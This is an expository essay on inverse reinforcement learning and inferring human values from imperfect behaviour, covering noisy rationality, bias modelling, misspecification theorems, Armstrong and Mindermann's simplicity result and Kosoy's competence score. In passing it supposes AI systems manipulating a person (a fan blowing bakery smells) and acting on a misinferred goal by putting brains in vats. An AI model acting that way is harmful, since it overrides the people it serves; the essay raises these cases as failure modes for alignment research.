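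Whether an ambiguity matters depends on what the learner will do with the reward. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) build on earlier work by Joar Skalse and others to work out which ambiguities matter for which uses. If an AI only has to walk her usual route for her, any reward function with the same optimal policies as hers will do. If the best policy may be unavailable, the AI needs the whole ranking of policies. Two reward functions give the same ranking exactly when they differ by some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and shifting reward between chance outcomes, as in the bare shelves example. If the town may change, even the right ranking isn't enough, and none of the standard planners can guarantee a reward function that stays correct. The AI that buys up the pastries has this problem, because its own actions change the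 town.

### What noise reveals

If the woman is perfectly rational and goes left every evening, the observer learns only that she prefers pastries. Most work in IRL assumes instead that she is *noisily rational*, also called Boltzmann rational. This is the rule that MacDermott and colleagues use for imperfect agents, with a higher β for more careful choices:

P(a) ∝ exp(β · V(a)).

With two options, the ratio of their probabilities depends only on the difference in value. Suppose she goes to the bakery on seven evenings out of ten. Then

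β · (V_left − V_right) = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85.

β could be 0.85 and the left route better by 1, or β could be 8.5, meaning she chooses much more carefully, and the left route better by only 0.1. The product of β and the difference between the routes is 0.85 in both cases. Watching her for ten thousand evenings would let us estimate that product more precisely, but we still couldn't work out either factor.

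A learner that assumes the wrong β recovers a rescaled reward function, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Rescaling doesn't change the ranking of policies, so the error does little harm when the learner models one person whose β is the same in all her choices. It matters more when somebody has to compare the strength of two people's preferences, because a careful person with mild preferences behaves just like a careless person with strong ones. It also matters when one person's β varies. If she is tired on the way home but careful about the menu for her sister's wedding, an observer who assumes a constant β will conclude that she cares far more about the menu than about her choices on the way home, which may be false.

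The noise in her choices also shows how much more she values one option than another. Suppose that on evenings when the bakery is shut, she can buy fruit or go home with nothing, and she buys fruit 85% of the time. Since ln(85/15) is about 1.7, the gap in value between fruit and nothing is about twice the gap between a pastry and fruit, which matches the original scale of 3, 2 and 0. If she were perfectly rational, her choices would have revealed the order of the three options but not the sizes of the gaps.

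### Changing the surroundings

An observer who can alter the town learns much more. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that an observer who can set the transition probabilities freely, and watch an optimal agent under each setting, needs only a small number of experiments to learn the reward function as completely as behaviour allows. As when measuring utilities with gambles, the observer varies the chance that the bakery has pastries until the woman switches streets. Each trial halves the range where the switching point can lie, so ten trials locate it to within about a thousandth.

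Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch worked out in 2021 how much a single extra environment can add when the agent is noisily rational. If we measure rewards in units that make β equal to 1, the planner's formula rearranges to

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ · E[V(s′)],

where π(a | s) is the probability that she takes action a in state s, and V(s) is the value to her of being in s. The observer can measure π but not V, and any V gives a reward function that fits. One environment with ten states and four actions therefore gives 40 rewards that depend on ten unknown numbers. A second environment, with different transition probabilities or a different discount rate, gives a second expression for each of the same 40 rewards, with ten new unknowns. Setting the two expressions equal gives 40 equations in 20 unknowns. Unless the environments are too alike, these fix the reward function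 up to an added constant. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a further proof, from 2022, that with sufficiently varied environments the learned reward can carry over to a new one even when the observer hasn't fully identified it.

These results partly answer the earlier worry about evidence, because observing the woman in varied environments removes most of the ambiguity left by a single route. But they hold only if she knows the rules of each new environment. If the observer halves the bakery's stock and she doesn't notice, the observer learns nothing from her unchanged route about how she weighs a pastry against fruit. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats the agent's model of the world as a further unknown, and considers which actions the agent might take in a new situation under every explanation the observer can't rule out. With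 people, an observer is also limited to changes that happen anyway, such as holidays, closures and new prices.

### A woman who gives in

So far the planner has been right. Now suppose roadworks close the right street, so the woman has to walk past the bakery to reach the greengrocer's. A pastry gives her 4 when she eats it and −3 one step later, when she regrets it. Fruit gives her 0 when she eats it and 2 one step later. In total, the pastry is worth 1 and the fruit 2.

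She discounts *hyperbolically*, weighting a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + d). When she leaves work, the bakery is ten steps away and the greengrocer's twelve. The pastry is then worth 4/11 − 3/12, or about 0.11, and the fruit 2/14, or about 0.14, so she sets out to buy fruit. At the bakery door, the pastry is worth 4 − 3/2 = 2.5 and the fruit, now two steps ahead, only 2/4 = 0.5, so she goes in. An observer who assumes noisy rationality sees her repeatedly buy pastries and concludes that she wants them.

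Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe a program that can avoid this mistake. It jointly infers the agent's rewards, beliefs, noise level and strength of discounting, as well as whether she is *naive*, and expects to stick to her plans, or *sophisticated*, and foresees that she will give in to temptation. On a small map with two donut shops, a noodle shop and a vegetarian café, a naive agent who prefers the café takes the shortest path there, passes a donut shop and ends up inside it. A sophisticated agent with the same tastes takes a longer route to avoid the temptation. Her detour suggests that she prefers the café, since someone who simply liked donuts would have no reason to make it. But she may instead have gone that way for noodles, without knowing that the noodle shop was closed.

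In one test the agent ate donuts in two episodes out of three and made the detour to the café in the other. The program gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café. A version without inconsistent discounting inferred that she preferred donuts, and had to treat the trip to the café as noise. Evans and colleagues then put the same question to 50 people, and 54% chose the café. That is very weak support, because it is close to an even split. (They report a margin of 7 points, but for 50 yes-or-no answers a 95% margin would be nearer 14.)

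Their other experiments fit the program better. When 120 people had already seen evidence that the agent liked the café, they rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of her route. Smaller groups without that background wrote their own explanations, and ranked false beliefs and plain preferences above temptation. The program's top three explanations matched theirs. This shows that its inferences about donuts are roughly like people's, though people could share a mistake, and Evans and colleagues want a better standard than human judgement. The program also includes only the biases its designers wrote into it, so it would have to treat any other bias as a taste, a belief or noise.

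### Learning the planner

A learner could try to work out the planner from data instead of listing the biases in advance. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann had proved that if the planner can be anything, any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues therefore assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. The learner also either knew the person's rewards in some tasks or started from the assumption that the person was close to optimal.

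The experiments used twelve simulated demonstrators on 14-by-14 grids with rewards on seven squares. One demonstrator was optimal, and five were biased in different ways. These five were naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident about where their moves would take them, or underconfident about it. The other six were noisy versions of these first six. Each learner saw 8,000 demonstrations. Its score was the share of the maximum achievable true reward that a perfect planner would collect by planning for the reward the learner had inferred.

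| The learner's approach | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assume an optimal demonstrator | 67.0% |
| Assume a noisily rational demonstrator | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner, with rewards known in 7,000 tasks | 89.5% |
| Learn the planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learn the planner and rewards together from scratch | 2.6% |

The learner in the last row inferred almost nothing useful about the rewards, yet it predicted behaviour better than the learner that started from an optimal planner. On new grids with the same rewards and different walls, it predicted 72.4% of the optimal demonstrator's moves, against 63.6% for the other learner. The planner and reward function it learned worked well together, but the reward function was useless by itself. This counts against the hope that a system trained only to predict people will learn their values as a separate,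 usable part.

Learning the planner also lowered scores. For the optimal demonstrator, an exact planner scored 98.1%, while the learned ones scored between 86% and 89%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the gain from learning the biases, and that for the foreseeable future designers would need to combine data with some knowledge of human biases. Better networks would presumably reduce the loss, but they wouldn't be enough for the learner that started from scratch, because too many pairs of planner and reward fit the behaviour.

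More recent work mostly keeps some structure and relaxes one assumption at a time. Earlier methods assume the person's policy is fixed, whereas *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models someone who is still learning what she likes or how things work. A newcomer to the town might go left for a month because she hasn't discovered the greengrocer's, so a learner should give her later evenings more weight than her first ones. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) lets how far people look ahead vary with their situation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) doesn't assume an optimal demonstrator, and works with a set of feasible rewards instead of a single reward.

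### When a bias helps

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a bias can reveal a person's values if the observer knows what the bias is. They simulated a driver merging into traffic with one of four possible sets of preferences, so identifying hers took two bits of information. When she planned seven steps ahead, she merged in much the same way whatever she wanted, and the observer learned less than a hundredth of a bit. When she planned only three steps ahead, she drove off the road to overtake the car in front if she valued speed enough, and the observer learned a full bit.

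The finding also held outside driving. On 20 small random problems, they tried a range of biases, including optimism, an illusion of control and several kinds of short-sightedness. With enough data, every bias except a distorted sense of gains and losses was, at some strength, more informative than perfect rationality. They also proved that noisy rationality can be arbitrarily more informative than perfect rationality, for the reason the woman's gaps illustrate.

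When the observer wrongly assumed that a biased person was noisily rational, however, its inferences were often worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. A roughly correct model recovered much of the loss. In many cases, the observer did better than it did by assuming noisy rationality if it knew the type of bias but not its strength, and even if it mistook one form of short-sightedness for another. These results are encouraging for building f from a fairly short account of how people plan, but they all come from simulations. Chan and colleagues explain that to check an inference about a real person, an experimenter would already need to know that person's true rewards, and any way of finding them out would depend on assumptions about the same biases.

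### How wrong the planner can be

No model of a person is perfect, so it matters how much a small error in the model of their planning distorts the inferred values. Skalse and Abate proved in 2022 that a learner that assumes noisy rationality will still find a reward function with the right optimal policies if, in every situation, the person takes the best action more often than any other and takes every action sometimes. A learner that assumes perfect optimality has no such guarantee. The woman at the bakery door doesn't meet the first condition, because she buys the pastry on most evenings. People often give in to a temptation more than they resist it, and the result doesn't cover those cases.

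Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a distance between reward functions that runs from 0, when the two rank all policies alike, to 1. At 0.5, the two are almost unrelated. Skalse and Abate proved that if the learner's discount rate differs at all from the person's, the learner can't guarantee a reward function within any distance below 0.5 of the true one.

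The walk home shows how this can happen. Suppose a reward function gives −200 for turning into the bakery's street and 203 for getting home with a pastry. Without discounting, the left route is worth 3 and the right route 2, just as before. If each step counts for 1% less than the previous one, the left route is worth −200 + 0.99 × 203 = 0.97 and the right route is worth 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, so the same function now favours fruit.

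A second theorem covers errors about where actions lead, and a third covers small errors in measuring the behaviour. Someone who goes left on 50.1% of evenings behaves almost the same as someone who goes left on 49.9%, though they have opposite tastes. Skalse and Abate's distance ignores scale, so it counts mistaking one for the other as a complete error. That seems too harsh if the person is nearly indifferent, but it is fair if they have strong tastes and choose carelessly.

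These theorems concern what a learner can guarantee, so they are little help in predicting what it will usually infer. A learner with any preference for small numbers, or for functions with few non-zero entries, would choose 3 and 2 over −200, 203 and 2. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions could remove such cases, as long as the true one is still allowed. If Kosoy is right that values have a simple general form, a learner could use that form as the restriction. The simplicity would then make the inference more stable as well as the description shorter.

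Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also prove that a very small error in the planner can produce a very large error in the reward, but their proof needs a person whose oddities fall on exactly the actions that the learner happens to observe. Under a further condition, they show that

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(π* ‖ π̃)].

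Here θ* is the set of numbers that define the true reward function, and θ̃ is the learner's estimate of them. KL measures how badly the assumed planner π̃ predicts the person's real behaviour π*, and c is a constant that comes from the condition. Halving this prediction error halves the bound on the error in the reward.

The condition, *log-concavity*, roughly requires that if a rising reward makes an action less likely, raising the reward further never makes that action more likely again. A sophisticated woman's behaviour could violate it. As pastries become more tempting, she at first turns right less often, but once she no longer trusts herself on the bakery's street, she starts turning right more often.

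Hong and colleagues tested their bound on simulated biases and on a moon-landing game played by ten people, where the learner had to infer where each player was trying to land. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers moved the assumed planner from near-optimal play towards the way people really played, the error in the inferred landing site shrank, with no sign of sudden failures. This is some of the only evidence here from human behaviour, but the "value" was a single number between 0 and 1, which is much simpler than a person's tastes.

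Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues measure error by the numerical difference between rewards, so that a reward of 0.001 for pastries counts as close to one of −0.001. They also object to the assumption that only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. Both objections are fair, and they limit the encouraging results to cases in which the designers already know which few quantities matter. In those cases, the evidence suggests that better models of people lead to better inferences, and the negative theorems don't contradict that.

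*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds a related guarantee for learners that watch a person in several environments. If the person acts everywhere as though she had one slightly mistaken reward function, the reward function the learner infers carries over to new environments about as well as her own would. This guarantee fits someone who has slightly misunderstood a task better than it fits someone who orders fruit online in the morning and buys a pastry that evening, because no single ranking of pastries and fruit explains both choices.

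### What the person notices

The observer can also go wrong by representing the situation differently from the person. Standard IRL assumes that the person sees everything relevant. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) considers drivers with limited attention on a course with traffic cones, parked cars and patches of ice. A driver who is concentrating on the cones may not notice the ice between them. An observer who assumes full attention can still explain her path by inferring that she gets a bonus for driving over ice, and the paper's comparison with ordinary IRL allows for such a bonus. This explanation might predict her path quite well, but an assistant that relied on it would steer her towards ice.

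In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) argue more generally that a person's values depend on the concepts she uses to understand her situation, so a learner that ignores those concepts will make systematic errors about her values. They propose that the learner infer her concepts and values together.

An observer whose map contains streets but no shops, for instance, can explain the woman's evening route only by supposing that she likes the left street. That explanation fails when the bakery moves to the other street and she follows it. If Wentworth is right that the things people care about are natural abstractions, a learner would have a good chance of putting bakeries on its map without being told to. It would still need to know which bakeries she had noticed, because if she walks past a new one every evening without seeing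 it, her route doesn't show whether she would like its pastries.

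## Separating a person's values from their mistakes

Methods that infer a reward function from imperfect behaviour start with some knowledge of how people go wrong, such as a list of biases or an assumption that people are nearly optimal. A learner without this knowledge could consider every pair of planner and reward function, and choose the simplest pair that fits the person's behaviour. Scientists choose between theories in roughly this way, and it usually works well. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that it can't work for values, and they prove most of the steps in their argument.

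They assume the learner already knows the environment and the person's whole policy π, so it has nothing left to learn by watching. They write p(R) for the policy that a planner p produces from a reward function R. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with π if p(R) = π. The learner has to choose between compatible pairs.

### Five accounts of one walk

Behaviour alone doesn't rule out any reward function. For any reward function R and policy π, there is a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. This planner returns π when given R, so the planner and R together are compatible with π. Rearranging the town doesn't help, because such a planner can return whatever the woman does in each new arrangement.

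Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial, but it has a serious consequence for an AI meant to help people. The AI's *regret* is the difference between the most reward it could have earned under the person's reward function and the reward it actually earned. Tom Everitt and colleagues had already proved that, whatever the AI does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible. If the largest possible regret is 100, then for anything the AI does, some reward function consistent with all the woman's behaviour gives it a regret of at least 50.

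Suppose that she turns left at the fork whenever the wind carries the smell of bread to her, and right otherwise. These five pairs all produce that policy:

| Account | Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Left if she smells bread, otherwise right, whatever the rewards | 0 for everything |
| Greedy | Take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for turning left when she smells bread and for turning right when she doesn't, 0 for any other turn |
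| Anti-greedy | Take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for those same turns, 0 for any other |
| Tempted | Left if she smells bread, otherwise go for the treat with the highest reward | Fruit 3, pastry 2 |
| Opposite | Left if she smells bread, otherwise go for the treat with the lowest reward | Fruit −3, pastry −2 |

Armstrong and Mindermann call pairs like the first three *degenerate*. She has never made a mistake on the indifferent and greedy accounts, while every choice she has made is a mistake on the anti-greedy account. Most people who knew her would probably choose the tempted account, on which she likes fruit better but can't resist the smell of bread.

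The choice between these accounts matters once an AI acts on it. Suppose the AI could put a fan behind the bakery to blow the smell to the fork every evening. On the tempted account, using the fan would manipulate her, roughly in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, because it would push her into situations where she does badly by her own reward function. On the greedy account, the fan would make no difference, because she gets a reward of 1 every evening anyway. On the opposite account, the fan would help her by keeping her away from the fruit.

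### Why simplicity doesn't help

A preference for simple explanations normally rules out silly ones. For example, the theory that the sun will rise every day until next Thursday and then stop includes an exception that makes it longer for no benefit. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the degenerate pairs don't have this needless extra length.

They measure simplicity by description length, K. Let (p, R) be the simplest compatible pair. A program for this pair becomes a program for the policy if we add a short instruction to apply p to R, so

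K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c₁,

where c₁ is the length of that instruction. No compatible pair can therefore be much shorter than the policy itself.

It also takes very little code to turn the policy into a degenerate pair. The indifferent planner is a wrapper that throws away its input and returns π. The greedy pair needs a loop that finds the action with the largest reward, plus a rule that gives 1 to whatever π prescribes. The anti-greedy pair needs a couple of minus signs as well. If c₂ is the length of the longest of these additions, then for each degenerate pair

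K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + c₂ ≤ K(p, R) + c₁ + c₂.

For example, if her policy took a million bits to describe and c₁ and c₂ were a hundred bits each, every degenerate pair would be within 200 bits of the shortest possible explanation. Even the most insightful account of her real tastes and weaknesses could be at most 200 bits shorter than any of these pairs.

The tempted account and its opposite are just as hard to tell apart. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of the reward function and then does what p would do. Applying −p to −R reverses the sign twice, so it gives the same policy as applying p to R. One short instruction converts a program for (p, R) into a program for (−p, −R), and the same instruction converts it back, so the two descriptions have the same length to within a constant. A learner that favors simpler hypotheses therefore has as much reason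 to believe that she hates fruit as that she loves it.

Because description length depends on the programming language, Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their theorems to "reasonable" languages, in which steps such as applying p to R or reversing a sign are short. This excludes, for example, a language in which the tempted account is the single symbol 0 and every other account is very long. The restriction is mild, since ordinary programming languages seem to qualify, but "reasonable" has no generally accepted definition.

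### What is still a conjecture

The proofs show that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum length and that a pair ties with its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann also believe something stronger, that any pair people would find reasonable is well above the minimum. If so, a learner that relied on simplicity would actively reject the right answer instead of merely failing to single it out. They label this a conjecture and support it with qualitative arguments, partly because nobody has a formal definition of a reasonable pair. (They note that a definition would probably already solve the problem.)

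One of their arguments is that human biases are full of detail. In a well-known experiment on *anchoring*, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A full account of a person has to include how strong this effect is, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair therefore contains a lot of information, but much of it is already in the policy, which includes what the person would pay in every case.

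Armstrong and Mindermann add that a reasonable pair contains information the policy lacks, because people disagree about what counts as a mistake. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational choice in a standard puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of survey questions can also change how people describe their own values. How someone decomposes the woman's policy would therefore partly reflect their culture, personality and recent conversations.

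This is good evidence that people's judgements vary, but describing variation can take few bits. If there were a million reasonable accounts of the woman and a program could list them, picking one would take only 20 bits. If the full description is long, most of its length must be in the program that lists only the reasonable accounts. Their last argument is that people have looked for such a procedure for thousands of years without finding one. This suggests that the procedure isn't obvious, but it is weaker evidence that the procedure is long, since many short proofs took centuries to find.

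A program like this would be close to Kosoy's f, the general rule that takes an agent and returns its values. Suppose that f can work from behaviour and that it returns the person's planner too. Then we could describe the reasonable pair by describing the policy and applying f, so

K(reasonable pair) ≤ K(π) + K(f) + c.

If f takes ten thousand bits, as in the invented example near the start, the reasonable pair could be about ten thousand bits longer than the degenerate ones. That is less than a page of text, but a learner that halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit would assign the reasonable pair a probability about 2^10,000 times lower. So Kosoy could be right that f is short, even if Armstrong and Mindermann are right that a learner won't find it by looking for the simplest explanation of what people do. Someone would have to build f into the learner, as Kosoy intends.

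### Charity and other assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term *normative assumptions* for whatever a learner needs beyond observation and simplicity, such as assumptions about which reward functions are likely or what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They compare this need to David Hume's claim that no description of what is implies what ought to be. People can tell each other's tastes from their mistakes, and often agree about which is which. Since the theorem applies to people as well as machines, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some normative assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. They hope that a fairly small set would be enough, with data supplying the rest.

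The philosopher David Lewis worked on a similar problem in his 1974 paper "Radical Interpretation". He imagined a man called Karl about whom we know every physical fact, including how his body would move in any circumstances, and asked how these facts determine what Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean. Part of his answer was that the beliefs and desires we attribute to Karl should give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis also used a *principle of charity*, by which we should attribute to Karl the beliefs and desires he ought to have, given the life he has led.

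In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), Lewis worried that perverse attributions could fit a person's behaviour as well as sensible ones. For example, we could say that Karl wants a long life unless he was born on a Monday, in which case he wants to live for an even number of weeks. If Karl was born on a Tuesday, this fits everything he does. Lewis excluded such desires by requiring that the contents of a person's attitudes be as natural as possible. For him, a property is more natural if it has a shorter definition in terms of the world's fundamental properties. This resembles description length, except that the language's basic terms are those fundamental properties rather than terms a programmer chose.

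Lewis's requirement would count against the greedy account of the woman if a desire for fruit is more natural than a desire to turn left whenever the air smells of bread. It doesn't help an interpreter choose between the tempted account and its opposite, because a desire to avoid fruit is as natural as a desire to get it. Charity does help, since people generally have reason to want food and little reason to seek out whatever they most dislike. But charity is a normative assumption, because an interpreter who uses it has to start with some view about what is worth wanting.

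Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion from the engineering side in 2015. He imagined having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and asked for any reasonable approximation to what she wants. He called this the easy version of the problem, and thought it was still wide open. A learner that treats the person as optimal will copy her mistakes. To do better, it needs a model of those mistakes, but the table doesn't mark which entries are mistakes. In most of machine learning, better predictions are a sign of a better model, but the model that best predicts her behaviour also reproduces everything she gets wrong. Christiano therefore thought modelling mistakes was the central difficulty, and that more data wouldn't remove it. The neural network that Shah and colleagues trained from scratch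 is a small example of the problem, because it predicted behaviour fairly well but learned almost nothing useful about rewards.

### Kosoy's competence score

Kosoy disagrees about how much the theorem shows. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she writes that Armstrong and Mindermann argued that nobody can attribute a utility function to an agent from behaviour alone, and that she argues the opposite. She looks for a simple goal that the agent serves surprisingly well, rather than the shortest pair of planner and reward.

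Suppose that an agent follows the policy π, and let U(π) be how well that policy serves the utility function U. Let ξ be a probability distribution over policies, and draw a policy π′ from it at random. The agent's *competence score* for U is

g(U) = −log₂ Pr[U(π′) ≥ U(π)].

If one random policy in 1,024 would serve U at least as well as the agent does, g is 10 bits. In the version that *PreDCA*, a summary of one of Kosoy's talks, gives, the probability that U is what the agent wants is

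Pr[U] ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / Pr[U(π′) ≥ U(π)] = 2^(g(U) − K(U)).

The probability of a utility function U doubles with each extra bit of competence, g(U), and halves with each extra bit of description length, K(U). The difference, g(U) − K(U), also measures how much of an agent something is. A table does extremely well on a utility function that rewards being exactly that table, but specifying this function requires describing the table in full, and the length of that description cancels out the competence.

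This formula is the core of PreDCA (since renamed Physicalist Superimitation), Kosoy's scheme for identifying the people an AI should assist. Many programs could have produced the behaviour of whoever switched the AI on, and the AI picks the one for which g(U) − K(U) is highest. It then excludes candidates whose g is far outside the human range, which should help to keep out hostile superintelligences. It also favours candidates whose actions affect it most directly, so it would choose the person at the keyboard over someone in the next room. The AI counts only what people wanted before it started, so it can't make its job easier by changing what they want.

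To use the formula, the AI has to work out which programs the physical world is running. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, proposes a way to do this. Standard theories of ideal agents describe the world through the agent's own inputs and outputs, so a hypothesis about physics needs extra rules to specify where in the universe the agent is. Kosoy and Appel's agent instead has joint beliefs about the physical world and the outputs of programs, and a construction called the *bridge transform* determines which programs are running. Roughly, a program is running if the world would look different had the program's output been different. If a computer has just checked whether a large number is prime, a different answer would have put different text on its screen, so the checking program is running. In the same way, the AI should be able to find the program that the woman's brain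 is running and calculate g for it. An odd feature of the theory, which Kosoy and Appel point out, is that its agents can never prefer that a computation not take place. They therefore can't regard any world as worse than an empty one, though people apparently can.

### A hundred choices

Suppose a woman who wants fruit chooses between fruit and a pastry on 100 working days. She takes the fruit on 80 days and lapses on the other 20. If ξ is uniform, a random policy amounts to tossing a fair coin each day. The probability that it takes fruit on at least 80 days is about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so her competence score for eating fruit is 30.7 bits. Practically every random policy avoids fruit at least as well as she does, so her score for avoiding fruit is almost exactly zero.

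The formula therefore separates a goal from its opposite, which simplicity alone couldn't do. It does so by assuming that agents tend to serve their goals better than chance, which rules out a planner that skilfully pursues the reverse of what the agent wants. By contrast, the goal-directedness score of MacDermott and colleagues gives a goal and its opposite the same value. Kosoy's assumption is normative in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, but weak enough that few people would reject it.

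The score is misleading for people who usually give in to temptation. If a woman who prefers fruit buys a pastry on 85 out of 100 evenings, her score is about 42 bits for pastries and zero for fruit.

A goal tailored to her behaviour is a more serious rival. The "copy" goal gives 1 for doing exactly what she did on all hundred days and 0 for anything else. Only one policy in 2¹⁰⁰ satisfies it, so its g is 100 bits, but its description has to include her lapses. There are about 5.4 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 days out of a hundred, so listing random lapses takes about 69 bits, plus up to 7 to say that there were 20. If "fruit" takes 10 bits to describe (an invented figure), the copy goal takes about 10 + 69 + 7 = 86. It scores 100 − 86 = 14, while fruit scores 31 − 10 = 21.

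Fruit wins by only a small margin on this scale, because most of the policies that do at least as well as hers lapse exactly 20 times. The number of bits she loses by lapsing is therefore almost the same as the number needed to specify when she lapsed.

Now suppose that her lapses follow a short rule. She gives in on each of the 20 Fridays in a hundred working days, perhaps because she is tired by the end of the week. If "except on Fridays" takes 15 bits, the copy goal takes only 25 and scores 75. It beats the plain goal of eating fruit by 54 bits, or odds of more than ten million billion to one. The formula therefore assigns her the goal of eating fruit from Monday to Thursday and a pastry on Friday. That might be what she wants, since plenty of people treat themselves at the end of the week, but the formula would assign her the same goal if she regretted every pastry.

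More data makes this worse. If she keeps lapsing at the same rate for a thousand days, listing her lapses as random errors takes about 717 bits, so the learner favors the copy goal whenever some rule generates those lapses in fewer bits. With a uniform ξ, the longer a learner watches, the more confident it becomes that she values her systematic mistakes.

A commenter on *PreDCA* pointed out the extreme case. If a person takes more actions than the number of bits needed to specify their brain, a uniform ξ leads the AI to conclude that they want to act exactly as a copy of their brain would. This condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because a full policy includes what the person would do in every possible situation. Another commenter thought the problem would arise even without this condition, since specifying one more action adds only one symbol to the description of U but divides the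 probability by N, the number of available actions. But a symbol that picks out one of N actions takes log₂ N bits, so the added length cancels the gain unless the actions follow a pattern.

### A simplicity prior over policies

The same commenter expected a different ξ to solve the problem. If ξ gives more probability to simple policies, then doing something that follows a short rule is no longer impressive. Suppose ξ gives a policy of description length K a probability of about 2^(−K). With small constants left out, the results for the hundred days are:

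| What she might want | K(U) | g − K(U), uniform ξ | g − K(U), simplicity ξ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 10 | 21 | 0 |
| To avoid fruit | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly what she did, with random lapses | 86 | 14 | 0 |
| Exactly what she did, with lapses on Fridays | 25 | 75 | 0 |

The copy goal no longer wins, because its g is now about the same as its description length, but the fruit goal no longer wins either. "Always take the fruit" is a 10-bit policy that serves the fruit goal better than she does. A random policy therefore does at least as well as her with a probability of at least about 2^(−10), so her g can't be much more than 10 bits. The learner can't tell whether she wants fruit, nothing, or exactly what she did. This is nearly the same as Armstrong and Mindermann's result, except that the opposite goal now loses by 10 bits.

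The commenter assumed that any policy that serves a simple goal better than the observed person does would be too complicated to matter. That may be true of goals that take skill, though it isn't true of choosing fruit. Describing the goal "win at chess" might take a couple of thousand bits, including the rules, while the shortest program that plays as well as a grandmaster at a normal speed might take a million. The grandmaster's g for winning is then close to a million bits, far more than the goal takes to describe. The goal "play exactly the moves the grandmaster plays" takes about as many bits to describe as its g, so it scores roughly zero.

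The words "at a normal speed" are needed because a very short program can play perfect chess by trying every continuation, but it would take more time than is physically available. So ξ has to penalise slow programs as well as long ones. Kosoy's earlier definition of goal-directed intelligence does this by penalising a policy for the time and memory it uses as well as for its length.

Kosoy's formula with a simplicity prior therefore deals with the degenerate accounts when a person is good at something difficult. People are good at many difficult things, such as holding down a job or bringing up a child, so this probably covers much of what they care about. But suppose the woman skilfully keeps her family healthy and also has a pastry every Friday. Adding "and a pastry on Fridays" to her goal makes it 15 bits longer, but also about 15 bits harder to satisfy by luck, because a policy that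 satisfies it has to include the same rule. By this rough count the two goals tie, so the formula doesn't determine whether the pastry is a treat or a lapse. Kosoy argues that where an imperfect agent's values are only roughly defined, a learner needs to infer them only roughly. That seems acceptable for pastries, though a similar tie over an addiction would matter more.

A different commenter on PreDCA pointed out another problem with favouring a simple U. An ordinary person's behaviour serves happiness as measured by chemical states in the brain about as well as it serves the happiness people would want if they were much wiser, so g hardly distinguishes the two. The chemical version is probably easier to describe, and if it is 50 bits shorter, the formula favours it by about a million billion to one. An AI that acted on the result might put everyone's brain in a vat and keep it pleasantly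 stimulated.

Kosoy is fairly optimistic that some formula along these lines is correct, but she has described this one as her best guess after thinking for a short time. She would be more confident in it if someone proved both that a highly competent agent's utility function is nearly unambiguous and that a second agent, which infers that function and has better information, can get the first agent better results than the first could get alone.

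At least one attempt to state such a result has failed. A commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* questioned a conjecture on utility functions, asking whether one could change the function far from what the agent does and still leave its policy optimal. The respondent conceded that the conjecture was false as stated, because one can set the utility to zero after an action the agent never takes, and suggested repairs. The example is a little artificial, but an AI that can do things the woman never could would need to know how she values those untried possibilities. K(U) is also uncomputable, so an AI could only estimate it, though its estimates would improve as it reasoned for longer.

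### Whether preferences are facts

Even a perfect formula would leave open whether it described preferences the woman already had or defined what her preferences were. A forum user called Veedrac raised this question about Armstrong and Mindermann's result. Veedrac accepted that simplicity can't separate the pair (p, R) from (−p, −R), but pointed out that these are mathematical functions. Veedrac argued that Armstrong hadn't shown the same for physical people, so simplicity might still distinguish someone who competently pursues a good outcome from someone who is systematically bad at pursuing a bad one.

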